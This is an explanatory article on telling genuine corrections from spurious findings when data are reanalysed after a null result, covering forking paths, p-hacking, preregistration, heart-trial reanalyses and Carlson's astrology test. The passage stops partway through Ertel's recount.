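# Reanalysing data after a null result: telling a correction from a spurious finding

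## Why an analysis chosen after seeing the data can mislead

A post-hoc reanalysis is an analysis of existing data chosen after seeing the original results. It often follows a null result, in which a test did not show the effect being studied. The analyst gives some cases more weight, looks at one subgroup, changes which cases are included, or switches to another statistical test, and then reports an effect. Sometimes this corrects a real mistake in the first analysis, and sometimes it picks out a chance pattern. The two can be hard to tell apart because a careful analyst can give a sensible reason for almost any of these changes.

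Disputes over reanalysis arise in clinical trials, experiments on astrology and extrasensory perception, and, more recently, safety evaluations of AI models. In safety work, people often take a null result as reassurance, so an analysis that hides a real effect can do as much damage as one that produces a spurious one.

### A guessing test

Suppose a volunteer says she can foresee coin tosses, and an experimenter has her call 100 of them. Someone without that ability would get 50 right on average. Scores vary around that average by luck. The standard deviation, the usual measure of this variation, is the square root of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5, so a score of 60 is two standard deviations above chance.

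The p-value turns that distance into the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect and the analysis had been fixed in advance. A guesser scores 60 or more about 2.8% of the time, so the one-sided p-value, which counts only high scores, is 0.028. The two-sided p-value also counts scores equally far below chance (40 or fewer) and is 0.057. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less, so 60 correct calls are significant on the one-sided test but not on the two-sided one. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) accepts one-sided tests where the question has a direction. But the experimenter has to choose the direction before the tosses. If she waits to see whether the score is high or low and then runs the matching one-sided test, she doubles her rate of false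 alarms.

The calculation behind a p-value of 0.028 assumes that the volunteer is guessing, so the p-value does not mean that there is a 2.8% chance that she is. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn against this reading in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance. The misreading persists even among people with advanced statistical training, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies.

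Now suppose she scores 55. The one-sided p-value is 0.18, a null result. True hit rates from roughly 45% to 65% all fit this score reasonably well, and a hit rate of 60% would be a remarkable gift, so it would be a mistake to conclude that she has no ability. Greenland and colleagues explain that, in general, a large p-value means only that the data are not unusual if there is no effect, and the same data may be just as ordinary under many other hypotheses.

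How much we can learn from a null result depends on statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. To pass a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, the volunteer needs at least 59 correct calls in 100 tosses. She passes about 62% of the time if her true hit rate is 60%, but only 24% of the time if it is 55%. With 1,000 tosses, the power to detect a 55% hit rate rises to about 93%.

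### Many looks at the data

The 0.05 threshold limits the risk that a single test gives a false positive, an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose the experimenter runs twenty independent tests on the volunteer, using coins, cards, dice and seventeen other things. If the volunteer has no ability, each test has a 95% chance of coming out null, and the chance that all twenty do is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 64%.

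A multiple-comparison correction deals with this by setting a stricter threshold when several tests are run. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For twenty tests, each p-value must fall below 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, and the chance of at least one false positive drops to just under 5%. The stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect. On the coin tosses, the volunteer now needs 65 correct calls instead of 59, and if her true hit rate is 60%, the power of that test falls from 62% to 18%.

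The correction also requires a count of the tests, and the right count is often unclear. A reader commenting on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), gave an example. Researchers plan to compare three doses of a drug, then notice in the results that women on the high dose did much better than men on the low dose, and test that difference. They have run only one test, but three doses and two sexes make six groups and therefore fifteen possible pairs, any of which they might have tested if it had stood out. Another commenter calculated that the p-value would have to fall below about 0.0034 to be as strong a result as a p-value below 0.05 from a single planned comparison.

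### Why running only one test does not help

Choosing a test after seeing the data can raise the false-positive rate even if the analyst runs only one test and reports it. Suppose she divides a set of tosses into two independent halves of equal size, and a pure guesser has exactly a 5% chance of passing a one-sided test on either half. She looks at the two scores and tests only the better half. That half passes whenever at least one of the halves would have passed, so her false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% rather than the intended 5%.

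If she tests the whole set first and turns to the better half only after a null result, her overall false-positive rate is higher still, about 11%. She could also easily justify choosing either half, by saying that the volunteer was still warming up in the first half or got tired in the second.

This is the core of an argument from Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*. The forking paths of the title are the many analyses that could have been run had the data looked different, and they undermine a p-value even if the researcher ran only one. Write *y* for the data, *T* for the test, and φ for all the choices that go into it: which cases to exclude, how to code the answers, which groups to compare. Gelman and Loken distinguish four procedures:

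- A single standard test with no choices to make, *T*(*y*).
- A test with choices fixed beforehand, *T*(*y*; φ).
- One test whose choices depend on the data, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)).
- A search through many tests that ends with a report of the best one, which they call fishing.

Gelman and Loken think most researchers accused of fishing run only one test but let the data influence how they do it. These researchers usually reply, truthfully, that they ran one analysis, and they take this to show that they fixed their choices beforehand.

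The psychologist Daryl Bem reported in 2011 that students could sense the future. In his first experiment, 100 students guessed on which side of a screen a picture would later appear. They were right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures, against the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.01), but did no better than chance for other pictures. Critics said that Bem had searched his data for a result. Bem and two colleagues answered that the hypothesis about erotic pictures came from earlier experiments, not from exploring the data.

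Gelman and Loken accept that account of the motives but say the problem remains. A success rate above chance on all pictures would have counted as evidence of precognition. So would success on the non-erotic pictures alone, since one could argue that the erotic ones were distracting. Improvement over the session would have suggested learning, and decline, fatigue. A difference between men and women would have been easy to explain too. Even a score below chance on the erotic pictures could have been explained by arousal interfering with the students' foresight. One scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and the p-value of 0.01 applies only to the one Bem reported.

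A p-value compares the actual result with results that could have occurred but did not, so it depends on what the analyst would have done with those other results. Gelman and Loken agree that it sounds unfair to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran, but say that the criticism follows from this definition. Gelman's *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016) raises the same objection to the American Statistical Association's advice to disclose every analysis conducted, because such disclosure leaves out the analyses that other data would have prompted.

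A researcher may insist that she would have run the same analysis whatever the data. Nobody can check this directly, but there is some indirect evidence against it. Gelman and Loken point to two studies of women's behaviour over the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 with all other days and reported that women at peak fertility more often wore red or pink. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, dropped the rest, and reported that fertility shifted the politics of single and married women in opposite directions. Both choices of days were defensible, but the two teams chose differently despite having such similar theories, which suggests that the choices did not follow from the theory.

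This argument does not show that any particular finding is false. Nor does it tell us how far off a particular p-value is, because that depends on how many other analyses the analyst would really have tried. It matters most where effects are small and measurements are noisy. If the volunteer had called 90 of 100 tosses correctly, no plausible number of alternative analyses would explain the result.

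It can still be worth looking for unexpected results. Another commenter on Gelman's post recalled tumour data in which the results depended strongly on the weekday of the biopsy, an effect no one would have planned to test for. The laboratory processed Friday's samples on the following Monday, and the extra time in the freezer had affected them. The finding was post hoc but correct, and it was believable because anyone could check the freezer explanation, rather than because of a p-value.

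### Fixing the choices in advance

The usual safeguard is an analysis plan, a dated record of the outcomes, exclusions, tests and thresholds that researchers will use, written before they see the results. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the plan fixes φ before *y* is known. Its most important entry is the primary outcome, the single result that will decide the question. Other measurements may be interesting, but they cannot change that answer. Lodging the plan with a public registry or a time-stamping service is called preregistration.

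A plan must be specific to be useful. "We will test whether she can foresee coin tosses" leaves almost everything open. The template that Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) describe has eight short questions, which cover, among other things, the exact analyses, the rule for excluding observations and the number of observations. A plan lets readers see which analyses came first. Simmons and colleagues stress that researchers can still explore the data further.

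Readers also have to compare the plan with the published report. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* (2014) reviews 22 studies of this question and reports rates of disagreement between trial documents of 7% to 88% for analysis methods and 61% to 100% for subgroup analyses. Some of those percentages are based on very few trials (the 88% is seven out of eight), so the range is more informative than either end of it. Opinions differ on whether the date of a choice matters in itself or only as a sign of how the analyst made it.

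### P-hacking and HARKing

P-hacking is often confused with forking paths. Simmons and colleagues, who coined the term "p-hacking", define it in their 2018 retrospective as running many analyses on the same data and reporting only those that are statistically significant. With forking paths, the analyst may have run only one test, but would have run a different one if the data had been different. Gelman and Loken regret the spread of words like "fishing" and "p-hacking" because they sound like accusations, and honest researchers who know they ran one test conclude that the warning does not apply to them.

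Kerr (1998) defined HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", as writing up a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. The glossary of the research-training group FORRT gives the example of a researcher who finds an effect in one subgroup and then writes an introduction that predicts it. An analyst who openly says she noticed an effect afterwards is not HARKing. Her p-value still has the forking-paths problem, but readers know that the hypothesis came after the results.

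### How quickly the errors add up

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how a few common forms of flexibility affect the false-positive rate. For each situation they tested, they simulated 15,000 datasets with no real effect, starting with 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was statistically significant.

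| Freedom the analyst uses | Significant at 0.05 | Significant at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Ten more observations per group if the first test is null | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Adjusting for gender, or testing whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Three conditions, comparing any two or all of them | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Outcomes and extra observations together | 14.4% | 3.3% |
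| Outcomes, extra observations and gender together | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four together | 60.7% | 21.5% |

No single row looks alarming, but an analyst who uses all four liberties has a 60.7% chance of finding an effect in pure noise. That figure assumes the analyst keeps going until something works, so it is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of what researchers typically do. However, the simulation leaves out many common choices, such as dropping participants.

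The same team also ran a real experiment to support an impossible claim, that listening to a song can make people younger. They reported that, after adjusting for the age of each student's father, students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than those who heard an instrumental track (20 students in total, p = 0.040). Every statement in the report was true, but it left out that there had been 34 students and a third song, that the students had answered ten other questions, and that the team had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. It also left out that without the adjustment, which was defensible, the result was null (p = 0.33).

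Simmons and colleagues think a Bonferroni correction would not have solved this, because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given result. Without a strict rule for counting those choices, researchers would also have flexibility in how they apply the correction.

### Why a null result adds pressure to keep looking

Researchers tend to stop analysing when a result is significant, but look for what went wrong when it is null. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (2014) describes the routine in basic research: researchers collect more data, remove a few outliers, transform the numbers, try another test or redefine the outcome until they reach significance or run out of money, time or curiosity. Because they check for errors only after disappointing results, they correct errors that worked against the hoped-for effect but leave in those that favoured it.

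None of this requires bad faith. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to real ambiguity about the best analysis combined with a wish for a significant result. When several options are reasonable, people tend to persuade themselves that the one that "worked" was the right one. Gelman and Loken use a study of men's arms to show how reasonable such a choice can seem. The researchers used arm circumference as a proxy for upper-body strength, and reported that strength affects how far men press their own interests over economic redistribution. The link between bigger arms and opposition to redistribution was stronger among men of high socioeconomic status. Among the American participants, though, that pattern was not significant on the set of questions used in Denmark. It became significant after the researchers removed two questions they judged unreliable in the United States. Gelman and Loken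 grant that this decision may make perfect sense, but they object that it depended on the data, so the resulting p-value should not be taken at face value.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that a null result encourages subgroup analysis most when investigators have a stake in the answer. *The influence of study characteristics on reporting of subgroup analyses* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2011) examined 469 randomised trials published in 2007. When the primary outcome was not significant, 67% of industry-funded trials reported subgroup analyses, compared with 40% of other trials. When the primary outcome was significant, funding made no clear difference. Among trials without industry funding, a null result had almost no association with subgroup reporting after adjusting for sample size, journal and similar factors. This is only a correlation, and it covers only published subgroup analyses,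 which are probably fewer than those that investigators ran.

### How the same freedom can produce a null

An analyst who would prefer to find nothing has just as many choices. If the volunteer's true hit rate is 60%, she passes the test on all 100 tosses 62% of the time. If the analyst splits the tosses into halves and reports only the weaker half, she passes about 11% of the time. A strict correction for tests that nobody cared about would also hide her ability, as would excluding her best session as an outlier.

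Greenland and colleagues point out that the p-value calculation assumes nobody steered the analysis towards or away from significance. They expect steering away from significance where a sponsor has a stake in a null result, and cite some studies that found smaller estimates in such publications. A company that tests its own product for dangers has such a stake.

There is less direct evidence that researchers favour nonsignificant results than there is for ordinary p-hacking. Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, examined a case where researchers hope for a null result. Biologists who assign animals to groups at random often check that the groups do not differ in, say, body size. By chance alone, about 5% of articles should report a significant difference, which would be 12 or 13 of the 250 articles on animal behaviour in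 the study. Only four did (1.6%). Chuard and colleagues think it more likely that researchers left out significant results than that they adjusted the data until the difference went away, but they could not rule out either.

An analyst can even produce a null result without hiding anything, by assessing each study separately. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies of the same question, each with p = 0.10. None is significant at the usual threshold, so someone counting them could report five failures out of five. Combining them with a standard formula gives p = 0.01.

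## How to judge whether a reanalysis is a correction

Combining five null results into one significant result is a reanalysis. It is a correction if the researchers always planned to pool their studies, but much weaker evidence if someone picked those five out of thirty after seeing each result. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so judging a reanalysis requires looking at what the analyst changed and why.

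### Four kinds of reanalysis

Most reanalyses run an analysis that the researchers announced but skipped, fix a demonstrable error, replace a method whose assumptions failed, or use the old data to address a new question. The invented example of the volunteer who calls coin tosses can illustrate each type.

Suppose the analysis plan promised a one-sided test on all 100 tosses. The volunteer scores 60, but the experimenter runs a two-sided test instead, gets p = 0.057 and announces a null result. A critic runs the promised test and gets p = 0.028. Nobody chose that test because of the score, so the p-value has its usual meaning, and the critic has established what the experiment found under its plan. But the critic has to follow the whole plan. If the plan excludes the first ten tosses as practice, the critic has to exclude them too, even if the volunteer did well on them. A planned analysis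 can also be a poor one, even though it was announced in advance.

Now suppose she scores 52, for a one-sided p-value of 0.38. A video then shows that the answer key for the last twenty tosses was one row out, and against the right key she has 60 hits. Anyone can compare the key with the video without knowing the score, so the new count replaces the old one. This establishes that the first result was wrong, but it is weaker evidence that she can foresee coin tosses, since the experimenter may have looked for mistakes only because the score was disappointing.

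In another version, the count of 52 is right but the coin is bent. The experimenter tosses it several thousand more times without the volunteer and finds that it lands tails 60% of the time. The original test assumed a fair coin, which would give a guesser 50 hits on average. But this volunteer called heads 90 times and tails 10 times, and those calls would be right only 90 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6 = 42 times on average. Compared with 42, 52 is a good score (p is about 0.03). The extra tosses show that the original test was unsuitable, but they don't determine which test should replace it. The experimenter could calculate the expected score from the 60% estimate or from the share of tails in the original 100 tosses, or could analyse only the tosses on which the volunteer called tails. These tests may give different answers.

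Finally, suppose the coin is fair, the key is right and she scores 55, a null result. The experimenter notices that she got 32 of the 50 afternoon tosses right, which gives p = 0.03 for the afternoon alone. Nothing was wrong with the first analysis. Whether she does better in the afternoon is a new question, and the old data can show at most that it deserves a proper test. If her true afternoon hit rate were 64%, another 100 afternoon tosses would detect it nearly nine times in ten. Even if she has some ability, her true rate is probably lower, because the experimenter picked out the afternoon for its high score.

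### Questions to ask

These labels are easy to misuse, since an analyst with a new question can usually describe it as a failed assumption. Five questions help to tell them apart:

- Is the reason for the change independent of the result?
- Would the analyst have made the same change if the result had gone the other way?
- Does the change apply equally to all groups, and to hits as well as misses?
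- How many other defensible changes were available?
- Does the conclusion survive them?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the statistician David Cox give an example of a good and a bad reason for changing an analysis in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* (2006). An analyst plans to relate one quantity to another with a straight line, then switches to the logarithms of both. If she tried both versions and kept the more significant one, her p-value needs adjusting, though it may be hard to say by how much. They compare this to testing a sharpshooter by letting him fire and then drawing the bull's-eye around the holes. If she switched because the logarithms lie closer to a straight line, Mayo and Cox see no need to adjust the p-value and think the change makes it more trustworthy.

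The psychologist Mark Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, points out a difficulty. If the logarithms both fit better and give the more significant result, a judge has to guess at the analyst's motives. This is a real difficulty, but a judge often has more evidence than the final numbers. For example, an analyst who checked the fit before learning which participants were in which group could not have been influenced by the result.

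You can often find clues to what an analyst would have done with a different result. The same team may have used the original method without complaint in earlier studies that came out significant. Someone may have raised the problem before the results were in. It also matters who found the problem. A misaligned answer key is more convincing when a sceptic discovers it than when the volunteer's manager does. Rubin quotes the philosopher David Hull's remark that science does not need unbiased scientists, "only that different scientists have different biases".

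Unequal treatment can badly distort a result even when every correction is right. Suppose a clerk records one toss in ten wrongly, at random, turning some hits into misses and about as many misses into hits. If the experimenter checks all 100 tosses against the video, a guesser still averages 50 hits. If she checks only the recorded misses, she finds about five that were really hits, and the average rises to 55. A guesser would then pass the one-sided test 24% of the time, instead of less than 5%.

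The number of defensible alternatives is often larger than an analyst realises. Gelman's *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024) cites a count from evolutionary psychology, where researchers had assessed fertility in five ways, defined the onset of menstruation in three and classified relationships in three. Combined with some further choices, these options gave 168 possible analyses. Gelman accepts analysing data in many ways but thinks it is a mistake to choose just one. He prefers to run all the comparisons of interest and estimate them together by partial pooling, which pulls noisy estimates towards the average.

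If most of the defensible analyses agree, the conclusion does not depend on which of them the analyst chose. The finding could still be due to chance, because all 168 analyses use the same data, and a chance pattern in the data will show up in many of them. If the analyses disagree, any that no specialist would defend should not count against the finding. Two analyses can also seem to disagree because their p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05, even though their estimates are almost the same.

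### When the main result of a medical trial is null

Medical researchers have long faced this problem, because a trial can be very expensive and still show no significant effect on its primary outcome. In four heart trials, the primary analysis gave no significant result but a later one did. The ratios in the table compare how often the outcome occurred with and without the treatment, so a figure below 1 favours the treatment. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the effects that fit the data reasonably well.

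| Trial | Primary analysis | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| CAPRICORN (carvedilol after a heart attack) | Death or any hospital admission: 0.92 (0.80–1.07), p = 0.30 | Death alone: 0.77 (0.60–0.98), p = 0.03 |
| TOPCAT (spironolactone for heart failure) | All six countries: 0.89 (0.77–1.04), p = 0.14 | Without Russia and Georgia: 0.82 (0.69–0.98), p = 0.026 |
| CHARM-Preserved (candesartan for heart failure) | Time to first admission or cardiovascular death: 0.89 (0.77–1.03), p = 0.12 | All heart-failure admissions, including repeats: 0.75 (0.62–0.91), p = 0.003 |
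| STICH (bypass surgery for a weak heart) | Deaths by assigned treatment: 0.86 (0.72–1.04), p = 0.12 | Deaths by treatment received: 0.70 (0.58–0.84), p < 0.001 |

CAPRICORN comes closest to a case where researchers skipped an analysis they had announced. The original primary outcome was death from any cause, but the investigators changed it while the trial was running. American regulators rarely approve a drug when a trial fails on its primary outcome, but they approved this one after much debate. They could also draw on other evidence that drugs of this type help such patients.

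The case for leaving Russia and Georgia out of TOPCAT is that patients there had very few of the deaths and hospital admissions the trial was counting, which anyone can check. This suggests either that something went wrong there or that the patients were unusual. But the analysts dropped the two countries after seeing the results, and doing so moved the estimated hazard ratio only from 0.89 to 0.82. Doctors have disagreed about whether the remaining evidence justifies prescribing the drug.

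In CHARM-Preserved, the primary analysis counted only each patient's first event, so it ignored repeat hospital admissions. The new method included them, treated both groups alike, and was recommended by its authors for future heart-failure trials. That makes it a reasonable improvement, although they proposed it after a null result.

The later analysis of STICH has the smallest p-value of the four and one of the weakest justifications. Assignment to surgery was random, but some patients switched treatments, and those who switched may have been healthier or sicker than those who did not. Regrouping patients by the treatment they received therefore mixes the effect of surgery with the effect of being fit enough to have it. The investigators kept their null conclusion. After ten years, with more deaths, the comparison by assigned treatment did favour surgery, at 0.84 (0.73–0.97, p = 0.02).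 The regrouped analysis had found the right direction of effect but probably exaggerated the benefit.

Under medical guidance, researchers whose trial fails on its primary outcome can claim success on the evidence as a whole (though this is seldom justified), run a better trial, or accept that the treatment probably does not work. A better trial can settle questions that a reanalysis cannot. The CHAMPION PLATFORM trial of the anti-clotting drug cangrelor stopped early because success looked unlikely, and critics blamed its definition of a heart attack, which failed to pick out attacks that occurred soon after the procedure. The next trial used a more careful definition and found 22% fewer bad outcomes with cangrelor (p = 0.005).

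Sometimes the first trial is just too small, and reanalysing its data can't fix that. A trial of bisoprolol for heart failure, with 621 patients, gave a ratio of 0.80 for deaths (p = 0.22). Its successor, with 2,647 patients, gave a ratio of 0.66 (p < 0.0001).

The same guidance is strictest about subgroup findings. If a treatment shows no benefit overall but seems to help one group, it usually has to look useless or harmful in the rest, and such reversals are rarely plausible. The volunteer's good result in the afternoon has the same problem, because she scored 23 hits out of 50 in the morning. Experienced trialists struggle to name a case in which a later trial confirmed a subgroup benefit found in a null trial.

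### Does it matter when the analyst chose the analysis?

So far, we have treated a late choice as a warning sign, but researchers disagree about whether lateness is a fault in itself. Gelman and Loken's forking-paths argument is that a choice guided by the results undermines the p-value even if the analyst ran only one test.

Rubin (2023), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, disagrees. He accepts that the chance of a false positive grows with the number of tests, but he counts only the tests that the researcher uses to reach the stated conclusion. If she draws a conclusion from one test, the false-positive rate is 5%, whatever other tests she ran or might have run. Rubin says that if someone compares men's and women's taste for ice cream in many European countries and reports only the result for France, this may bias a claim about Europe but not one about France. Likewise, an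 analyst who adjusts for the age of participants' fathers can limit her conclusion to an imaginary series of studies that always make that adjustment.

In one of Rubin's examples, a researcher runs 20 tests with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, and the smallest p-value is 0.004, so the result is null. She then drops ten of the tests, keeping the one with the smallest p-value, and applies the threshold for ten tests, 0.005, which makes the result significant. Rubin says that the false-positive rate for her final claim, about those ten hypotheses, is still 5%. That is true if she would test the same ten every time. But if she always keeps the test with the smallest p-value, she will report an effect whenever any of the 20 p-values is below 0.005. If the tests are independent and there are no real effects, that happens 1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5% of the time.

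Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) proposes a third figure, the chance of a false positive given that the analyst selected this hypothesis for testing. Its example is an analyst who looks at many measurements and tests only the apparently large ones. Suppose each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and she tests those more than 1 away from zero. If there are no real effects, she will test about 32% of the measurements. About 5% of all the measurements will be more than 1.96 from zero, the usual cut-off, and she will test all of these, so about 16% of her tests will be false positives. To bring that down to 5%, she would need a cut-off of about 2.41.

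A reader of a reanalysis is usually in that position, because she would not have heard about the afternoon tosses if they had been unremarkable. The rate that allows for selection is therefore more useful to her than Rubin's. But his argument holds for someone who had her own reasons to care about afternoons, or about France, before she saw any results.

Rubin thinks selective reporting is harmful because it leads people to misinterpret real but trivial differences, and he suggests that the Beatles experiment may be an example. His example is hard to accept if the experimenters assigned the songs at random, because a song can't change a birth date, and any difference in age between the groups must have been due to chance.

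Mayo's criterion is more flexible about timing. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) bases the case for analysis plans on severity. A claim has passed a severe test if the method would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. Searching the data often destroys severity, but not always. Mayo gives the example of police who compare DNA from a crime scene with every profile in a database. They identify their suspect only after seeing the data, but the match is still strong evidence if the test hardly ever matches the wrong person, and each person they rule out strengthens the case against the one who remains.

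Fixing the answer key is acceptable even after the null result because the claim that the key was wrong has passed a severe test. If the key had been correctly aligned, comparing it with the video would almost certainly have shown that. The claim that the volunteer can foresee coin tosses is separate and needs its own test.

Severity also applies to null results. Mayo and Cox say that a non-significant result is evidence against an effect of a given size only if the test would probably have given a smaller p-value had that effect existed. The volunteer scored 55. If her true hit rate were 65%, she would have scored higher about 98% of the time, so her score is good evidence that her rate is below 65%. If her true rate were 60%, she would have scored higher about 82% of the time, so her score is weaker evidence that her rate is below 60%. For a rate of 55% the figure is 46%, so her score is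 hardly evidence at all that her rate is below 55%.

Some statisticians don't think it matters whether an analyst thought of a hypothesis before or after seeing the data. Under the likelihood principle, which many Bayesians accept, the data support the hypothesis equally well either way. Mayo replies that thinking of it afterwards still makes the analyst more likely to be misled.

Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that when researchers depart from their own plans, they can make a test less or more severe, and can also make the conclusion more valid. He considers five situations in which they might do so: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the failure of a background hypothesis on which the test relied. A common example of a violated assumption involves Student's t-test, which compares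 two averages and assumes that both groups vary by the same amount. If they don't, Welch's version is more suitable. Colleagues can assess the change by checking which other analyses were defensible and what results those would have given.

Rubin objects that this still leaves the false-positive rate impossible to calculate. A researcher willing to depart from the plan would use Student's test on some samples, Welch's on others, and something else when another surprise came up, and nobody can list all these possibilities. If she refuses to depart from the plan, she will sometimes use a test that does not suit the data. He concludes that a plan that allows departures makes severity no easier to assess than no plan at all.

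That conclusion seems too strong, because an unknown error rate isn't necessarily high. With groups of equal size, for instance, Student's and Welch's tests calculate the same test statistic and differ only in the reference distribution, so their p-values are usually close. A reader can run both and check the plan to see which was chosen first. Dropping a third of the participants could much more easily produce a false finding. Rubin is right, though, that departures from the plan are common. The surveys he collects found at least one in 59% to 93% of preregistered psychology studies and in 84% of neuroscience articles.

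In practice, the two sides ask much the same of researchers. Rubin recommends open data and reports of the results of many alternative analyses. Gelman also wants the alternatives shown, and calls preregistration "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that researchers should do everything they planned and then whatever else seems useful. Mayo and Lakens want enough disclosure for others to judge how each choice affected the test. The two sides still disagree about whether the p-value from an analysis chosen late needs adjusting, and about how much a preregistered plan adds once everything else is public.

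### Guidance on reporting departures from a plan

Recent guidance treats departures from a plan as normal and focuses on disclosure. Willroth and Atherton (2024) note that researchers rarely follow their plans perfectly, often for legitimate reasons, and designed a table for listing each departure. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, the journal *Psychological Science* now requires authors to state any departures and strongly encourages them to fill in this table. A template in the Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *PreReg* tool asks researchers to disclose and justify every change, and says that some changes improve a study.

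A dated record of a change, made before the results came in, is much better evidence of a correction than a justification written afterwards. *Update your preregistration* tells researchers who have not yet had access to the data to file a new, timestamped version of the plan, while the old version stays on record. They report later changes separately, when they submit the manuscript. The Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration* (2025) warns that each departure from the plan makes it harder to believe that nobody analysed the data opportunistically. It proposes registering a study in stages and keeping a logbook of when and why each change occurred.

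## Checking a reanalysis against the original plan: Carlson's astrology test

A plan also lets outsiders check a reanalysis that someone else does years later. Shawn Carlson's test of astrology is a good case to practise on because his report gives both the rules he set in advance and the raw counts. Carlson ran the test as a physics student at the University of California, Berkeley, and concluded in *A double-blind test of astrology* (*Nature*, 1985) that the astrologers had failed. In 2009 the psychologist Suitbert Ertel reanalysed the same counts and found some evidence that they had succeeded.

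Carlson gives the fullest account of the plan in *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983), a preprint of the *Nature* article. He describes the plan in retrospect, so readers have to take his word that he settled the methods before he analysed any data.

### How the test worked

Astrologers claim that they can read a person's character from a natal chart, which maps the positions of the sun, moon and planets at the person's birth. Carlson tested whether they could match a chart to its owner's results on a standard personality test. Three astrologers from the National Council for Geocosmic Research advised him on the design. They chose the California Psychological Inventory (CPI) because they thought the traits it measures were the closest to those that astrology can detect. The CPI has 480 true-or-false questions and gives scores on 18 scales, which are graphed as a profile. The advisers also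 listed about 90 respected astrologers who knew the CPI and had some background in psychology. Twenty-eight astrologers took part.

For each chart, an astrologer received three profiles, one belonging to the chart's owner and two drawn at random from the other volunteers. The astrologer rated each profile's fit to the chart from 1 to 10 and named the best and second-best fit. Neither the astrologers nor Carlson knew which profile was correct, because a physics professor, Richard Muller, kept the list that linked names to code numbers. Carlson sent out more than 220 charts and got usable answers for 116.

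Someone guessing would put the correct profile first a third of the time. The advisers predicted that the astrologers would do so at least half the time. Carlson decided to count the result as evidence for astrology only if it was at least 2.5 standard deviations above chance, a one-sided p-value of about 0.006. He would reject the astrologers' claim only if the result was at least 2.5 standard deviations below the predicted one half. With 116 charts, 52 or more correct first choices would count as a success, 44 or fewer as a failure, and 45 to 51 as inconclusive.

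The plan included a second test, of whether the astrologers placed the correct profile first or second more often than chance. The advisers made no prediction for this test.

### Falling short of 50% and doing no better than chance

The astrologers put the correct profile first for 40 charts. They gave no second choice for two of the 116 charts, which leaves 114 fully ranked.

| Place given to the correct profile | Number of charts | Expected from guessing | Standard deviations from chance |
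|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 of 116 | 38.7 | +0.3 |
| Second | 46 of 114 | 38 | +1.6 |
| Third | 28 of 114 | 38 | −2.0 |

Carlson drew two conclusions from these numbers. The first is that the astrologers fell far short of their prediction. At a true rate of 50% they would have got 58 first choices right on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4, so a score of 40 is 3.3 standard deviations below that average. Astrologers with the ability the advisers predicted would score that low in fewer than one test in a thousand. This result meets the standard in the plan, and no reanalysis has overturned it. Even *Reappraisal of 1985 Carlson study finds support for astrology* (2009), a blog post favourable to Ertel's findings, acknowledges that the astrologers did worse than they had predicted.

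The other conclusion is that the astrologers did no better than chance. Carlson (1988), in *Astrology*, a review of the research, went further and wrote that they "scored exactly chance". Their first choices were correct 34.5% of the time, against 33.3% expected by chance, but true rates from roughly 26% to 44% fit that score reasonably well. A true rate of 40% would astonish anyone who thinks astrology is baseless, yet at that rate the astrologers would have reached 52 correct first choices only about one time in six. More than a third of the time they would have scored 44 or fewer, which Carlson's rule would have counted as a failure.

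The test was therefore well suited to detecting the ability the advisers claimed, but poorly suited to detecting anything weaker. Ertel objects that a null result does not show that astrology is false. That objection applies to the claim that the astrologers did no better than chance, but the 50% prediction was specific enough to test directly, and Carlson rejected it.

### Ertel's recount of first and second choices

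Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, starts with the second test in the plan. (Ertel also defended a claim about the birth times of sports champions, discussed in a later section.) He complains that Carlson analysed the first, second and third choices separately and never ran the combined test that Carlson had announced. First and second choices together gave 40 + 46 = 86 hits. Guessing would give two-thirds of 116, or 77.3, with a standard deviation of 5.1. After the usual adjustment for counts being whole numbers, 86 is 1.61 standard deviations above chance, and the one-sided p-value is 0.054. A one-sided test is fair because Carlson had said he would look for a rate higher than expected.

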